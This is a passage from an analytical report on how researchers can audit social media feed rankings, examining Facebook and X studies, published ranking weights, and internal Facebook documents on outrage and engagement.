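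Their results for 2018 show why a control group may suit one change and not another. The break came in March 2018, with a likely range from early February to late April, which fits Shaw's three-month rise. Reactions to news fell by 21% while those to other pages rose by 9%, a relative fall of 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 65% fall to a 50% rise. The drop in reactions to news was clearly smaller than the one after 2021, but we can't tell from the study whether the 2018 change hurt news more than other pages.

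MSI demoted posts from brands as well as publishers, so in 2018 it affected Netflix and Walmart as well as CNN. If Facebook had demoted every page equally, the change for news pages relative to non-news pages would have been zero, however severe the demotion. Average reactions per post on the non-news pages fell by a quarter from 2017 to 2018 in the raw data, which may reflect such a demotion. The fall doesn't appear in the study's model, which limits the influence of the largest pages and compares longer periods.

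Talaga and colleagues tested whether news and other pages had followed parallel trends before 2021 and found no significant difference. But the yearly estimates ranged from a 28% relative fall in 2018 to a 43% relative rise in 2016, and their margins of error were wide enough that the test could have missed a substantial difference.

### Several changes behind one date

A sharp break is evidence about cause because it rules out many alternative explanations. A slow decline in trust in the media, for example, can't explain why engagement jumps in a particular month. But anything that changed that month could still be the cause, and Facebook changes its products constantly.

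Talaga and colleagues compiled a list of 399 changes that the company announced between 2016 and 2025, including new features, rules and bans as well as changes to ranking. That is between three and four a month, so if the changes were evenly spread, a window of one month on either side of any date would contain about seven, and almost any break would have a possible match. The researchers looked for events within a month or two of each break and chose the most likely one by considering the size and direction of the effect. This is reasonable, but it relies on judgment, and they found no clear cause for one break, in October 2022.

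In mid-2023, news fell by 57% relative to other pages. The nearest major changes were a limit on how many political posts people would see in a row, which Facebook introduced in April, and its ban on news in Canada, which began in August. Talaga and colleagues can't tell from the data how much each contributed, so they describe their estimates as the total effect of the changes made around each break.

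The January 2018 update presents the same difficulty, since Facebook changed how it treated comments, friends and publishers at the same time. An auditor can still learn something about the mechanism, because each part of the update should have helped different posts.

| Part of the change | Comparison that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| High points for comments | Posts of a kind that usually attracts comments, against posts that usually attract likes, from the same page |
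| Low multiplier for strangers | The same link shared by a close friend and by a stranger |
| Fewer posts from publishers | The same link shared by a friend and posted by the publisher |
| Preference for trusted sources | Trusted and distrusted outlets whose posts attract similar numbers of comments |

Each comparison adds a third difference to the usual two. If high points for comments were responsible, the types of post that tend to attract comments should have gained more views after January 2018 than other posts from the same page. The auditor should sort the posts by how similar ones performed before the change. Sorting them by the comments they received afterwards would confuse cause with effect, because a post that the feed shows to more people will usually get more comments. Most of these comparisons require view counts, and some require knowing who shared the link with whom.

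People also adapt to a new feed. A publisher that notices attacks doing well may write more of them, as the Polish party said it had. Comparing the few weeks before and after a change gives people little time to adapt, so the result mostly reflects the ranking itself, but the auditor may miss a gradual rollout. Comparing whole years captures the rollout but combines the effect of the ranking with how publishers and users responded to it.

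## Comparing the ranked feed with an alternative feed

An auditor can compare the ranked feed with a different feed at the same moment, without waiting for the company to change its feed. Suppose a user would see 12 hostile posts in the ranked feed and 8 in a feed that puts the newest posts first. The user has the same tastes and follows the same accounts either way, so the four extra posts must come from how the platform selects and orders posts.

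An auditor can compare the feeds by collecting both for the same person. Because each person's politics and friends are the same in both feeds, a modest number of users is enough to measure differences in content fairly precisely. But this can't show how several weeks on one feed would affect someone. To learn that, the auditor would have to assign people to feeds at random and survey them later.

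### Anger and hostility in Twitter's ranked feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected both feeds from Twitter users without the company's help, having preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. In February 2023, 806 Americans installed a Chrome extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets. Users could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. The two lists shared 2.35 tweets on average.

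The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side.

On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), the average author scored 0.35 in the newest-first feed and 0.55 in the ranked one. Milli and colleagues report this difference as 0.47 standard deviations, which compares it with how much average scores vary between users. Those averages vary less than the scores of individual tweets, so 0.47 makes the change in a typical tweet sound larger than it was. Most authors in both feeds probably didn't seem angry at all.

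Hostile political tweets made up 8.5% of the newest-first feed and 11.6% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 36%, or about one more hostile tweet in every 32. Among political tweets alone, the hostile share rose from 38% to 46%, a relative increase of only 21%. The two increases differ because the ranked feed also contained more political tweets. Both are correct, so an auditor has to say which one they are reporting.

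Readers can misjudge a tweet, especially one by a political opponent. Milli and colleagues therefore also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern. GPT-4 has biases and had no access to images or linked pages, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the readers.

This is much better evidence of direction than share counts, because it measures what Twitter would have shown to particular people. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and the study covers only the top of the feed.

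### Whether users wanted those tweets

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these, and scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ranked feed scored slightly higher than the alternative feed across all tweets (0.53 against 0.51), but lower for political tweets (0.47 against 0.52). These differences are small, and on average users wanted tweets from both feeds. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so spending more time there doesn't mean that people prefer the political tweets the ranked feed selects.

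In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a feed from the ten they valued most. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. However, nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

So users' preferences seem to explain some of the hostility but not all of it. Users said they wanted to see many of the attacks on their opponents, but much less often wanted to see the attacks on their own side that Twitter also ranked near the top. About half of the tweets in this small pool came from the engagement-based feed, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

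### Incivility and misinformation on Facebook in 2020

Researchers have also compared Facebook's ranked feed with a newest-first one in a much larger experiment that needed the company's cooperation. The political scientists Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta gave some of them a newest-first feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left the others on the ranked one. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

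That summary gives the first two columns of figures below, and the last column follows from them.

| Content on Facebook | Share of the ranked feed | Change with newest first | Share of the newest-first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

The last row matters most for the outrage case. Showing the newest posts first reduced uncivil content on Facebook by 43%, so the ranked feed contained about 1.75 times as much of it. Facebook had already cut the weight of reshares before the experiment began, and was setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero at about the time it started. The ranked feed still contained more uncivil content after those changes, which fits the idea that comments caused much of the difference but doesn't prove it. We also can't infer from this result how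 large the difference was in 2018. On Instagram, the newest-first feed did not reduce uncivil content.

Untrustworthy sources did better in the newest-first feed. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. A ranked feed therefore combines rewards for engagement with penalties, and comparing it with a newest-first feed measures only their combined effect. A platform could promote a lot of hostile content through one part of its score and remove most of it through another, and the auditor would see only what was left.

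The newest-first group also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than the ranked group. They spent 37% more time on it than the average monthly user in the United States, while the ranked group spent 73% more. If they also saw a fifth fewer posts, they saw about 55% fewer uncivil posts and about 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources, instead of 69% more.

### The dispute over Facebook's election measures

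Facebook changed the comparison feed in the middle of this experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's published study did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of links from more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

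If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the share would have been roughly 3.4% without them, instead of 2.6%. Switching to a newest-first feed would then have raised the share by about 28%, not 69%. The measures would have to have cut the share by about 41% to account for the whole difference between the two feeds.

Facebook's ranking therefore probably did reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources, though perhaps by much less than the headline figure. The 24% adjustment may be too large, because more than a third of the experiment took place before the election, or too small, if election misinformation surged afterwards and masked part of the measures' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues inferred the effect of the measures from a before-and-after comparison, which can't rule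 out other causes.

Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes some of the changes. He helped to write a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of them. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Facebook withdrew it in early December. Until 30 November, another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. The feed shown to the "ordinary feed" group therefore changed at least twice in the last weeks of the experiment. The hate speech measure would also have removed some uncivil content from the ranked feed, so Facebook's usual feed may have favoured incivility more than the experiment suggests.

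According to Jackson, Guess and his co-authors stood by their process and results and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original article said results might differ under another ranking system.

Random assignment makes the experiment a fair comparison of two feeds during those three months, because both groups lived through the same election. But the ranked feed from that period can't be assumed to represent "Facebook's algorithm" in general. Readers needed to know about the emergency measures to judge whether it did, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of the collaboration, notes that none of the original papers explicitly referred to them. Researchers can't settle the question by running the experiment again because, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*,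 Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020.

### From what people see to what they think

The newest-first feed changed what people saw, but Guess and colleagues detected no significant effect on users' political attitudes. These attitudes included affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Cunningham (2023) complains that most discussion of this result left out its size. The experiment could detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. That is small compared with the 1.1 standard deviations by which American polarization grew over 40 years, but participants took the survey after only about six weeks on average, and their friends kept their usual feeds. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An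 effect just under 0.03, which the experiment could have missed, would then mean a total effect of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. He still doubts that social media is the main cause, partly because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

The experiment may also have missed something because it took the ranked feed away from people who had already used it, sometimes for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both this change and the opposite one. Users of X could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters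 had used the ranked feed beforehand.

Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. About 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on newest first. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

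Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. A full reversal would have moved the index about 0.12 in the liberal direction. Instead it moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, and the margin of error, roughly 0.04, is too small to explain the difference. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarization, which agrees with the Facebook experiment.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the newest-first feed, and liberal posts gained less. The ranked feed also contained more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, while people who switched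 away from it kept the accounts they already followed. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the newest-first feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. About 12% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed any conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the whole shift in opinion, so seeing the posts for seven weeks presumably mattered too, and opinions may last once people have formed them. The effect of turning the ranked feed on is also estimated from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen to see the newest posts first and were older and more educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't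 change the results, but these users may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure.

Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by anger, so the experiment doesn't bear directly on outrage. It does show that finding no effect from switching the algorithm off doesn't mean the algorithm has no effect.

A feed experiment can also rerank only one type of content. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al.) did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted the ranked feed as it loaded, and a language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved those posts down the feed in one experiment and up in another, while control groups kept their usual order. The study lasted ten days and had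 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans with feeds in which at least 5% of the content concerned politics or social issues.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. The reordering also affected how angry and sad people felt, according to Stanford University (2025), where some of the team work. We don't know how long these effects lasted.

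The Facebook experiment would probably have detected a change in polarization as small as two points. In the American data that Cunningham cites, a rise of about 25 points corresponds to 1.08 standard deviations, so two points is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or three times the 0.03 that the experiment could detect.

One likely reason this experiment found an effect on feelings towards the other party, when the others didn't, is that it changed only hostile content. Facebook's newest-first feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and those changes may have had opposite effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues also chose people who saw a fair amount of politics and questioned them very soon after the reordering. Any of these factors, or the difference in platform, could explain why the results differed.

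Their experiment shows how moving hostile posts up or down affects people. It did not test whether X favours such posts, because the control groups used X's own ranking. To argue that X's ranking makes people dislike their opponents, an auditor would also need a result like Milli and colleagues', which shows that the ranking moves hostile posts up. Even then, the argument would combine two experiments that ran more than a year apart on a platform that kept changing.

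### How the choice of alternative changes the magnitude

A newest-first feed favours accounts that post frequently, although people often treat it as neutral. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organisations supplied about 27% of the newest-first feed and 11% of the ranked one. The difference probably arises both because X suppresses news and because the newest-first feed gives a lot of space to outlets that post all day.

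The ranked feed can also change the alternative. Suppose 6 of the first 20 posts in somebody's ranked feed are hostile. With invented numbers, an auditor could report any of these differences:

| Alternative feed | Hostile posts in the first 20 | Extra in the ranked feed | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from the accounts the user follows now | 4 | 2 | What would change if the user switched today |
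| Newest first, from the accounts the user followed before trying the ranked feed | 2 | 4 | What ranking has changed so far, including whom the user follows |
| The same ranking without posts from strangers | 5 | 1 | What recommended strangers add |
| The posts the user would choose | 3 | 3 | How far the feed departs from what the user says they want |

The ranked feed contains 1.5 times as many hostile posts as the first alternative and three times as many as the second. Milli and colleagues used the first, so their baseline already included some of Twitter's earlier effects on its users' feeds. They note that Twitter could have influenced which accounts people followed, and that users who post could have learned to write what the algorithm rewards. Both effects would probably make their estimate too low.

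The second alternative is also incomplete, because it still contains posts by people who write for a ranked feed, as the Polish party said it did. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers cannot remove that influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the related argument that randomized trials suit effects on separate individuals but not effects on a whole society, such as polarization.

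Even the direction of ranking's measured effect can depend on the comparison. Solomon Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* discusses another paper from the Meta collaboration, which compared the political news people could have seen with what the ranked feed showed them. Ranking appeared to increase the separation between liberal and conservative audiences when that separation was measured by website, but it made no difference when measured by individual link, which Messing considers the better measure. In the experiment with the newest-first feed, ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources.

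Auditors should report effects on content, attitudes and satisfaction separately. The Facebook experiment found large effects on content and none on attitudes, and Jackson writes that Meta has cited the project as proof that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. Someone told only that the algorithm "had no effect" could easily conclude that the feed didn't favour uncivil posts, when the experiment found that it did. Content is the most direct evidence of what a ranking objective favours. Attitudes matter for judging harm, but they can stay the same even when a feed strongly favours hostility. Auditors should also measure satisfaction directly, because people may spend more time on a feed without preferring what it shows them.

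None of these designs alone can identify a weight in the ranking formula. Switching from a ranked feed to a newest-first one removes every prediction, weight and penalty at once, along with most posts from strangers. Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's formula used ten types of predicted engagement in April 2023, and the extra anger they found could have come from predicted replies or any of the other types.

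## Finding which engagement signal is responsible: replies on X

Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranked feed favoured angry posts, but not which predicted action was responsible. In August 2026, a study of X suggested that it was replies. By the next day, X's former head of product had said that replies had been the main problem. Insiders rarely respond to audits so quickly, but this statement confirmed less than it seemed to.

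### Comparing users' values with what X promoted

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow. *Whose Values?* (2025) used a similar method, with an extension that downloaded seven batches of posts from the ranked feed and nine from the Following feed.

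The participants also answered a survey about their own values, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on labels from human readers scored each post for the same 19 values. Readers often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the model allowed for those differences.

For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. X promoted posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition, and demoted posts about caring and concern for everyone. The researchers then compared the order in which X favoured the 19 values with the order in which each person ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

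ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₉²) / 1140

where each d is the number of places between a value's position in one list and its position in the other. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give about 0.

The average correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A value's positions in two unrelated lists typically differ by 7.7 places (root mean square), and a correlation of −0.229 corresponds to 8.6 places. X's order was therefore slightly further from the average Democrat's priorities than a random order would have been. For Republicans, it was about as close as a random order. Posts from the accounts people followed fitted their values much better, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties.

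In a preregistered replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats appeared again, but we can't say whether X's ranking is slightly aligned or slightly misaligned with Republicans' values.

The gap between the parties is also hard to interpret. The article seems to use a single list of promoted values for all users. If so, Democrats may care more about the values that X demoted for everyone, and the gap doesn't show that X ranked posts differently for them.

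### Splitting engagement by type

X's ranking model learns from what users do, so Epstein and colleagues recorded the participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. For each type of action, they compared the values in the posts users acted on with the users' own values.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
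| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, so combining all three actions would have hidden this difference and shown only that people engage with posts that suit them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) gets this backwards when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That isn't true of likes and reposts, which made up the rest of the engagement.

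Only 961 actions, by 149 people, involved posts that the researchers had scored for values. If the 6.8% refers to these actions, the finding is based on about 65 replies, split between two parties and across 19 values, which is far too few to be confident that Democrats and Republicans reply differently. At the same rate, two weeks of recording would have produced about 900 replies.

Replies also can't easily explain the whole mismatch. If the feed simply added up these signals with positive weights, its correlation with users' values should fall, at least roughly, between the highest and lowest correlations of the signals. For Democrats, the correlation was −0.070 for replies but −0.229 for the posts X promoted to them. For Republicans, all three actions had positive correlations, but the correlation for promoted posts was slightly negative in the main study.

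Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop that could push the feed further. A Democrat replies to a post to argue with it, X's model learns that this person replies to such posts, and X shows more of them, which leads to more arguments. The loop is plausible, but the study didn't follow people long enough to observe it. Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs a causal test and more data.

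The researchers also found a possible rival explanation. Across all of X's users, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learned from everyone's behaviour might therefore show Democrats posts that fitted their values poorly, even if Democrats never replied to anything.

### What X has published about its weights

The code that Twitter released in 2023 gave the researchers a good reason to look at replies, so their suspicion didn't come from outside observation alone. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists weights from that code as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the main code contained only placeholders for the weights, and the actual numbers came from a separate repository for Twitter's machine learning.

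On 20 January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the code of a new ranking system for X. Musk had promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). But VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that the weights were hidden, so an outsider could see the structure of the formula but not how much a reply counted in it.

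X added the weights on 13 August, four days before the study came out. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) and Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) all walk through the code and give the same main values.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
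| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

A reply was thus worth ten likes in August 2026, down from 27. Neither release covers the autumn of 2024, when Epstein and colleagues collected their data. They cite 27, which was about a year and a half old by then. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platforms often change such weights and that Twitter updated its file soon after publishing it.

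As in Facebook's formula, these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. After the August release, people misread them and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day, as Antipov describes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. Part of a reply's high weight may likewise make up for how rarely people reply.

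An auditor therefore has to consider both how often people take an action and how much it counts. Suppose that X predicts actions accurately on average and that 68 of every 1,000 are replies, as in the study. With the 2023 weights, the replies earn 68 × 13.5 = 918 points. The other 932 actions earn 466 points if they are all likes and 932 if they are all reposts. So 6.8% of the actions produce about half to two-thirds of the points. With the August 2026 weights, the same replies earn 340 points, or 27% to 42% of the total.

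Even this calculation isn't enough, because only differences between posts affect their order. If a given viewer were equally likely to reply to every post, replies would add many points to every score without changing the order. Replies matter so much because some posts are far more likely than others to start an argument. An auditor should therefore multiply the weight by how much the predicted probability of a reply varies from post to post, which requires either the live predictions or a good substitute.

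The 2023 list also included actions that the study didn't record. For example, opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes earned 10 points, and someone might do this to read a quarrel without joining in. Posts that attract replies probably attract this kind of reading too, so an auditor who recorded only likes, reposts and replies could blame replies for an effect that came partly from reading.

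The published code might also differ from the system that X runs. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the parts released in 2023 were fake, but he called the release highly redacted and incomplete. Slashdot reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the August 2026 ranker. But according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, X did not publish the learned parameters of its live prediction model. Without them, outsiders cannot reproduce the probabilities that the weights multiply. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such an independent check would be more useful than another release of code.

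### What Nikita Bier confirmed

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to coverage of the study from his own account. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote, "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". (Ragebait is content that people post to make others angry enough to respond.) Bier said the company had known that angry replies caused people to see more ragebait. The month before, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

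Bier's statement about the cause is fairly credible. As head of product he could see internal experiments, and it is embarrassing for a company to have known that its feed was rewarding angry replies. He spoke after the study had drawn attention to replies, but he described something the company had known earlier. His statement and the high weight in the 2023 code make it likely that predicted replies were an important reason X promoted posts that made people angry. Most of the support for that conclusion comes from Bier and the code, because 65 replies couldn't have established it.

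Bier didn't confirm the rest of the study, and he said nothing about Democrats or users' values. A post in favour of tradition isn't necessarily ragebait, and ragebait can express values that its readers share. Epstein and colleagues measured promotion only among posts from accounts people followed, but much ragebait may come from strangers. According to 404 Media, Epstein cautioned that the study was observational and said he didn't know why Democrats seemed more affected.

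Bier's claim of a tenfold reduction is much less credible than his admission about the cause. He gave no data and didn't say how X had identified ragebait or over what period it had fallen. Unlike the admission, the claim also reflects well on the company.

His description of the change doesn't match the published code either. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. This raises the weight from 5 to 20, which is four times as much, not 15 times. Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15, or the live system may have differed from the code. Either way, his round numbers shouldn't be treated as measurements.

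Bier also wrote that it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies. But the August code still gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, or 40 times if the reply is to a friend's original post. X seems to have kept rewarding replies but changed whose posts benefit from them.

The public description of the change at the time would not have helped an auditor much. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported in July that X had started boosting users' replies in their friends' comment sections. This may be the same change or a related one, but a reader is unlikely to have expected a change to comment sections to reduce ragebait in the main feed.

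### Predicting what a change in one weight would do

An auditor who suspects a signal should predict what would happen if the company changed that signal's weight. This invented example uses the August weights for likes and replies and ignores all other actions. As in X's code, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. In it, a friend is someone the user follows who also follows the user.

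| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with X's bonus for friends | Score with reply weight 1 and no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative post by a friend | 1% | 2% | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| Provocative post by a stranger | 1% | 2% | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.019 |
| Holiday photo by a friend | 8% | 0.5% | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.045 |

Without the bonus, both provocative posts rank above the photo. The bonus lifts the photo above the stranger's post, as Bier's account would suggest, but it helps the friend's provocative post most, because that post has a high chance of a reply. If X instead cut the reply weight to 1 for everyone, the photo would rank first.

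The two remedies therefore have different observable effects. After X's change, people's feeds should have shown less ragebait from strangers and more angry posts by friends. The combined total could still fall a lot if most ragebait comes from accounts that don't follow their readers back, as seems likely for politicians and people who post to attract attention. If angry posts by friends also became less common, the bonus could not be the whole explanation.

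The prediction also gives a rough test of the tenfold claim. X shows about 35 posts per request, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. If ten of them had been ragebait, nine would have had to disappear, and the bonus could only have replaced them with original posts by friends. That's possible for a user with many active friends on X, but not for someone with two friends who rarely post.

### Looking for the predicted change

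Users without any mutual follows are a useful control group, since the bonus never applies to the posts they see. An auditor who had been recording feeds since the spring of 2026 could compare these users' feeds with those of users who have many mutual follows, before and after July. If ragebait fell by the same proportion in both groups, the bonus was probably not the cause. The groups differ in other ways, so the auditor would also have to check that ragebait was following the same trend in both before July. Some of the effect might reach the control group, because X's model is trained on everyone's behavior and friends may start to post differently.

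Auditors could also test the feedback loop without waiting for X to change anything. They could ask a random half of a group of volunteers not to reply to posts they disagree with for several weeks, and record everyone's For You feed throughout. If those volunteers' feeds became less provocative than the others', people's replies would be at least part of what makes their own feeds provocative. The test wouldn't isolate the effect of the reply weight, because replying less also changes the behaviour X's model learns from.

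X has since provided another way to test whether replies are responsible. By early December 2026 its software was labelling posts that push people to reply, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by an X user called Mick. X says that predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with this label. If replies drive ragebait, posts that openly ask for replies should fall in the feed once this takes effect. Posts that infuriate people without asking for anything might escape the label and keep their place, so comparing the two kinds of post would help to show whether the label works.

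The date is uncertain, however. X added the labels on 19 November with the feature switched off. It now looks them up while building the feed, but the public code doesn't include the final switch, which Mick bets is on. An auditor would have to find the date in the feed data.

The weights have also changed, and the raw numbers are again misleading. Mick reports that "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December and presents this as a harsher penalty. But the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty, measured in likes, fell from about 86 to about 79. If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, a reply is now worth about seven likes, down from ten in August. An auditor who found less ragebait in December could credit the new labels for the whole drop when part of it came from the higher weight on likes.

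## Checking the outside findings against Facebook's internal documents

Bier's account of X relies on the word of one former executive. The Facebook leak contains what many employees wrote while running the system, and some results of their experiments. This table compares the main outside claims with those records.

| Outside claim | What Facebook's staff recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive posts did best (Peretti, European parties, Rathje and colleagues) | Publishers and parties were turning to outrage, and toxic material was unusually common among reshares | Right about direction |
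| The 2018 change favoured comments (NewsWhip) | A long comment earned 30 points | Right |
| Favouring reshares rewarded provocation (European parties) | Researchers blamed reshares, comments and downstream MSI | Right but incomplete |
| The angry reaction had a special weight (many retellings) | All reactions had equal weight until September 2020 | Wrong |
| "Angry" was the top reaction in most samples of news and political pages (Rathje and colleagues) | It was the least used of six reactions across Facebook | Both true, because the samples don't represent the platform |
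| Like-minded networks spread less reliable news (Shaw) | Posts from close connections were more trustworthy | Unresolved |
| MSI may have given local Republicans their lead (Reuning and colleagues) | Newspaper accounts of the leak don't cover local parties | Untested |
| "Healthy" was a pretext for suppressing conservatives (Parscale) | Staff wanted to reverse a fall in engagement | Motive unsupported |
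| Facebook wanted anger (some critics) | Staff warned of the risk, and executives rejected or delayed some fixes | Tolerated, but no sign it was the aim |
| None | Some posts scored too high for demotions to work | Missed by outsiders |

### Evidence that the feed favoured provocative posts

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher wrote a memo called "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks". According to Metz, the researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and found the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. But a post that more people see will usually get more clicks and more negative comments, so this correlation could have the same weakness as outsiders' share counts. Facebook had the view counts to correct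 for that, but Metz doesn't report whether the researcher used them.

The memo also predicted that some publishers would take "the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". Five months later, Facebook's report on European political parties described much the same behaviour. The parties said that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically. Spanish parties felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". Although a Facebook employee recorded these accounts, they are the parties' own testimony, not experimental evidence.

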